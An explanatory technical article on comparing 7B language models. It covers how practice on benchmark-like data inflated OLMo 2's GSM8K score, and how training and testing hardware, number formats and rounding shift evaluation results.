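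The form of the solutions made a large difference. Training on a set of artificial problems with solutions written as computer code lowered the sample score to 25.0. Training on the set after another model had rewritten the problems and solutions in ordinary language raised the score to 65.5. The underlying problems were much the same, so training on solutions worked out in the way the test requires evidently helped a good deal.

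The successor, described in *Olmo 3*, has a second training stage of 100 billion tokens after pretraining. For this stage, the developers extended the approach from mathematics to code and general knowledge. Almost half of the data is artificial mathematics, question-and-answer pairs, instructions and worked reasoning, and the mixture includes the whole mathematics collection from OLMo 2. The developers built a new tool to remove test data from the mixture. They say they included instructions and reasoning to prepare the model for later tuning, and they report better results after that tuning as well.

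### Is practice real learning?

Many developers would say that a model which has practised for GSM8K has simply learned school mathematics, and OLMo 2 7B's results partly support them. Walsh and colleagues looked at only 200 of the 1,319 test questions during development and took the final score from the other 1,119, so the model solves about two thirds of problems that did not influence its development. They also set aside AGIEval, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA until the model was finished, and its scores on all three rose during the final stage. But they rose by only 3 to 6 points, compared with 43 on GSM8K, and some of those gains probably come from the falling learning rate.

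A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B suggests that another model can acquire most of this advantage quickly. The base OLMo 2 7B scores 67.5 on GSM8K, 11 points above the base Llama's 56.5. The Allen Institute later tuned both with versions of the same recipe, which includes practice on mathematics problems. The tuned OLMo 2 7B scores 85.1 on GSM8K and 32.5 on MATH, while the tuned Llama scores 87.6 and 43.7. OLMo 2 had lost its lead on GSM8K, the test it had practised for, and was 11 points behind on MATH, which has harder problems. Llama 3.1 8B had about four times the training compute, a difference that the base models' GSM8K scores did not reflect.

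Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept practice as a normal part of training and compare it to preparing for the 1968 Olympics. Mexico City's altitude favoured runners who had trained at altitude, and in response the organizers let everyone do the same. On this view, a high score after practice is real, but it doesn't show which of two models would be better if both had practised.

### Comparing a 2023 model with a recent one

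LLaMA 7B scores 11.0 on GSM8K, about 56 points less than OLMo 2 7B. OLMo 2 gained roughly 43 of those points in its final training stage, which used less than 4 percent of its training tokens. On MMLU, OLMo 2 7B leads LLaMA 7B by about 29 points, but it gained only 4 of them in the final stage. These divisions are rough because the scores come from different evaluation protocols, but the contrast between GSM8K and MMLU is far too large to result from the different protocols.

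Practice before the final stage of training may also have contributed to OLMo 2's scores. About 95 percent of its pretraining text comes from DCLM, a web dataset whose makers selected pages with the help of a classifier trained to prefer text that resembles instruction data and popular explanations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that such datasets are considered high-quality partly because they contain more text that resembles the tests.

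The 56-point gap fairly describes how much better OLMo 2 7B, as released, solves such problems, which is what someone who wants to use the model needs to know. But it is a poor measure of how much pretraining has improved since 2023. To measure that, both models should first be trained on the same practice problems. Training LLaMA 7B on the material that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for GSM8K would add 600 million tokens, or 0.06 percent of the number it was originally trained on.

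## Does the training or testing hardware change the scores?

Meta trained its 7B models on Nvidia A100 chips, Geng and Liu trained OpenLLaMA on Google's TPUs, and the RedPajama team trained INCITE 7B on older Nvidia V100s. The training chip seems to have little effect on the finished model unless the developers have to change their training settings to suit it. The chip used for testing can shift a score by several points when a model writes long chains of reasoning. The shift is probably a fraction of a point when the tester ranks given answers by the probability the model assigns them, as in most 7B comparisons.

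### What chip-hours measure

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Touvron and colleagues report 82,432 A100-hours for LLaMA 7B. Dividing the 6ND estimate of its training compute by that time in seconds gives the average speed of each chip:

4.02 × 10²² / (82,432 × 3,600) ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

Nvidia lists the A100's peak speed as 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit formats, so Meta's chips ran at about 43 percent of their peak. The table's chip-hours for OpenLLaMA are estimated from the training speed openlm-research reports.

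| Model | Chip | Chip-hours | Peak speed (10¹² per second) | Achieved speed (10¹² per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | A100 | 82,432 | 312 | 135 | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | A100 | 184,320 | 312 | 121 | 39% |
| OpenLLaMA 7B v1 | TPU v4 | about 126,000 | 275 | 88 | 32% |

Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time moving data and waiting for each other. Part of the difference between Meta's two models comes from the formula, which leaves out the computation that grows with context length. Including that computation makes the shares of peak about 45 and 42 percent.

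OpenLLaMA took about 53 percent more chip-hours than LLaMA 7B for the same estimated number of operations. The TPU v4's lower peak speed alone would add 13 percent, and the rest of the increase comes from OpenLLaMA's run using a smaller share of its chips' peak speed. Neither difference makes the model worse, since a slower chip can do the same calculations over more hours. The V100's peak is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a run like LLaMA 7B's would take about 90,000 V100-hours at full speed, compared with 36,000 A100-hours at full speed.

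A software update can also change how many chip-hours a training run takes on the same chip. Databricks, which now owns MosaicML, trained MPT models on AMD's MI250 chips and measured an average speedup of 13 percent after a software update. The number of chips can also be ambiguous, because AMD's similar MI250X chip appears to software as two devices. A comparison of training budgets should therefore use operations or tokens, which don't depend on how efficiently a developer used the chips.

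### Number formats and rounding

Hardware can affect the trained model through the number formats it supports. Computers store most numbers in a form like scientific notation, with some bits for the exponent and others for the digits. Language models mainly use three such formats:

| Format | Exponent bits | Digit bits | Largest number | Smallest number at full precision | Step from 1 to the next number |
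|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00006 | 0.00098 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0078 |

The 16-bit formats need half the memory of fp32, and chips process them faster. The bf16 format covers almost the same range as fp32 but stores fewer digits. The fp16 format stores more digits than bf16 but covers a much narrower range.

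This narrow range causes trouble in the backward pass, which calculates a gradient for each parameter to determine how the parameter should change. Many gradients are tiny, and fp16 rounds a gradient of 10⁻⁸ to zero, so the model learns nothing from it. To avoid this, developers use loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large constant, such as 65,536, before the backward pass. This scales up every gradient equally, so the gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes 0.00066, which fp16 can store. The software then divides the gradients by the constant in fp32 before it changes the parameters. If the constant is too large, some gradients exceed 65,504, and the software usually skips that update and tries a smaller constant.

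Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In fp32, both orders give the same result.

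A model's calculations contain sums of thousands of products, and different chips split up these sums differently, which changes the rounding. Two training runs with the same recipe and starting values will therefore drift apart on different chips. This probably affects scores about as much as changing the random seed, which gave ARC-Challenge scores a standard deviation of 0.8 points across Madaan and colleagues' ten 7B runs. There is no obvious reason why one chip's rounding should consistently produce better models.

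### Did older chips hold back INCITE 7B?

INCITE's V100 chips lacked the bf16 format, so Weber and colleagues trained in fp16, with loss scaling and a lower learning rate than LLaMA's. Other difficulties with the supercomputer mostly slowed the work. Its IBM processors needed a specially compiled version of PyTorch, the training software, and its slow network limited how many chips could work together. Adding more chips would have required larger batches, which the team expected to harm training, so they kept LLaMA's batch size of 4 million tokens.

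INCITE 7B scores 4 points below LLaMA 7B on HELM. Weber and colleagues attribute part of this gap to training in fp16, because it ruled out a higher learning rate. They did not repeat the run in bf16, so this is still a hypothesis. It also doesn't clearly explain why INCITE fell behind mainly on tests that rank answers by log-probability.

OpenLLaMA v1 gives the hypothesis some support. It was trained on the same data as INCITE but with a higher learning rate, and it scored about 1 point higher on the tests they share. If the V100s did hurt INCITE, they probably lowered its scores on those tests by about that much, though the two models also differ in their tokenizers and learning rate schedules. INCITE's learning rate fell linearly and LLaMA's followed a cosine curve, a choice unrelated to the chips.

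The smaller INCITE 3B, trained on the same supercomputer, beat other open models of its size by 2 to 7 points on a set of standard tests, which shows that old chips can produce a competitive model. But it was trained on 800 billion tokens, at least roughly twice as many as its closest competitors, so its scores don't rule out some harm from fp16.

### OLMo on AMD and Nvidia chips

Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of training hardware in *OLMo*. They trained the first OLMo 7B on two clusters, one with up to 1,024 AMD MI250X chips and the other with 216 Nvidia A100s, to check that their software worked equally well on both. Both runs used the same data in the same order. Most calculations were in bf16, with fp32 for storing parameters and adding up gradients. After two trillion tokens, the two models had "nearly identical performance" on the team's tests.

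Besides their chips, the runs differed in batch size and starting weights. Groeneveld and colleagues mention small differences in batch size and give two sizes, 2,048 and 2,160 sequences. The first divides evenly among the AMD cluster's 2,048 devices and the second among the 216 A100s, so the clusters probably determined the batch sizes. The training log *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* describes brief jumps in one run's loss, which the developers attribute to a bad random initialization. The results were similar despite these differences, which suggests that none of them mattered much, although two effects could in principle have cancelled out.

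The scores of the two released models are less similar. On the six tests for which both have published scores, the model from the main run averages 65.4 (Groeneveld and colleagues) and its twin 64.0 (Kandpal and colleagues). The two papers give identical scores for LLaMA 7B on all six tests, so they probably used the same evaluation protocol. But the main model was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens and the twin on about 2 trillion, so the 1.5-point gap (calculated before rounding) isn't evidence of a difference between the chips.

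The chips did differ in energy use. Groeneveld and colleagues estimate that the AMD run used 135 megawatt-hours and the Nvidia run used 104, though the runs may not have been equally long.

### A reproduction on newer chips

Hardware rarely changes alone. For example, openllama-7b-base is an outside attempt to repeat OpenLLaMA 7B v2. Its developer trained it in bf16 on newer Nvidia H100 chips, and it scored higher than v2 on HellaSwag and MMLU. The higher scores may not come from the chips, because the developer may also have mixed the data sources in different proportions, and the learning rate listed on the model's Hugging Face card is unusual.

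According to the card, the learning rate follows a cosine schedule "starting at 3e-5", a tenth of LLaMA's peak rate. This may be a mistake, since LLaMA's schedule ends at that same rate. If the figure is right, the model did well with a learning rate far below INCITE's, which would weaken the case that a low rate hurt INCITE's performance. Either way, the comparison can't show whether H100s produce better models than TPUs.

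### Long answers

When a model writes an answer, rounding errors can have large consequences, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. Greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token, should give the same answer every time. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.8 to 43.9 percent in one run, while in another "have" led by 0.01 points.

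Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model in 12 set-ups, with two types of Nvidia chip, two or four chips at a time, and three batch sizes (here, the number of questions processed together). The tests included AIME'24, which has 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, 500 problems from MATH, and the easy part of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The table shows the standard deviation of each score across the 12 set-ups, in points:

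| Model | AIME'24, bf16 | AIME'24, fp32 | MATH, bf16 | MATH, fp32 | Programming, bf16 | Programming, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 1.67 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 | 2.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

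The first two models reason at length before they answer and could use up to 32,768 tokens, while the other two were limited to 2,048. Longer answers contain more places where two tokens are almost equally likely. If one token in a thousand were close enough to flip, about 18 percent of 200-token answers would change, but nearly all 10,000-token answers would. AIME'24 is also a small test. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems.

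Yuan and colleagues recommend fp32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. To save memory, they also developed a method that stores the parameters in 16 bits but calculates in fp32. Scores usually vary less in fp16 than in bf16, but on AIME'24 the second reasoning model's standard deviation was higher in fp16, at 6.00.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects when models choose tokens at random. It tested the same models on five computing clusters. AIME'24 scores varied by up to 8 points for a 1.5B model and 6 points for a 7B model, even though each score was an average over several random seeds. Some of this variation is probably sampling noise. With the paper's usual ten seeds and its reported spread of about 6 points between them, the highest and lowest of five averages would typically differ by 4 or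 5 points on identical hardware, so the 7B result is weak evidence of a hardware effect.

Changes in the text often leave the overall score almost unchanged. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports running the same requests through a 1.7B model on two recent Nvidia chips. The output differed in about 58 percent of requests in the two main sets of tests, but accuracy differed by at most 1 point in every configuration. Of 54 confidence intervals for the differences, two excluded zero, about as many as chance would produce if they were 95 percent intervals. Evidently, some answers became wrong while others became right, or the wording changed but the answer stayed the same. The two chips share a basic design, so other pairs might differ more.

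Among the usual tests for 7B base models, GSM8K and HumanEval are the most sensitive to hardware because the model writes out a solution. These models' answers are usually short, so the results for the two non-reasoning models are the better guide. If each score had a standard deviation of about 1 point, two equally good models tested on different set-ups would typically differ by 1.4 points. That is well below Llama 2 7B's 3.6-point gain on GSM8K but closer to its 2.3-point gain on HumanEval, which could already be due to chance.

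### Ranking given answers

Most 7B comparisons rely on multiple-choice tests, in which the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of answers. The model's own choices never become part of the prompt, so an error can't affect later predictions. Rounding differences between machines change the result only when the two best options are nearly tied.

*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) gives an idea of how often hardware changes a model's answers. It uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in bf16 and ranks multiple-choice answers by their average log-probability per token. In one experiment, repeated measurements agreed on 385 of 388 items. The other three were near-ties that flipped because chips added numbers in different orders. In another experiment, all 11,900 items agreed. Different versions of the A100 gave identical numbers, but the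 RTX A6000's numbers differed from theirs.

Even the higher rate, 0.77 percent, would have little effect on a benchmark score. On ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions, about nine answers would change. If each change is equally likely to gain or lose a correct answer, the typical net effect is √9 = 3 questions, or 0.3 points. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, about 108 answers would change, with a typical net effect of less than 0.1 points. Both effects are far smaller than the standard error from the choice of questions, and than the 24 points that the ranking rule alone can add on OpenBookQA.

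Some base models may have more near-ties than this. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities varied on three Nvidia chips and one from Huawei. The variation was similar for all the models and chips, and was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A model that has barely learned to answer with letters, such as Falcon 7B, probably gives each of the four letters a probability of around 0.25, so its choices should flip more easily. But those choices are mostly guesses, so flipping them should leave the score near 25 percent.

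### Batch size and number format in testing

A single chip can also give different results from one run to the next. Fu and colleagues explain that the order of operations depends on what else the chip is processing. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), argues that the main cause is the batch size. A public server groups requests from many users, so the batch size changes with demand, and the software may add numbers in a different order. The company says CPUs and TPUs have the same problem. If this is right, a tester who runs an open model on one chip with a fixed batch size and fixed software should get the same score every time.

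An unsuitable number format can harm results more than a change in the order of sums. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), most models ran in fp16 on Nvidia T4 chips, which, like the V100, lack bf16. Gemma 3 4B produced infinite or undefined values on two of the three tests, probably because some of its internal numbers exceeded fp16's range. The researchers had to repeat those tests in fp32 on two chips.

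The same risk exists in principle for the 2023 models, because openlm-research's example code loads OpenLLaMA in fp16. Most parameters stored in bf16 convert to fp16 without loss, since fp16 keeps more digits, but the calculation can produce much larger numbers that are too large for fp16. A tester can catch this failure by checking for infinite or undefined values. That check doesn't reveal when a small numerical difference has changed which of two nearly tied answers wins, because the result looks like any other answer.
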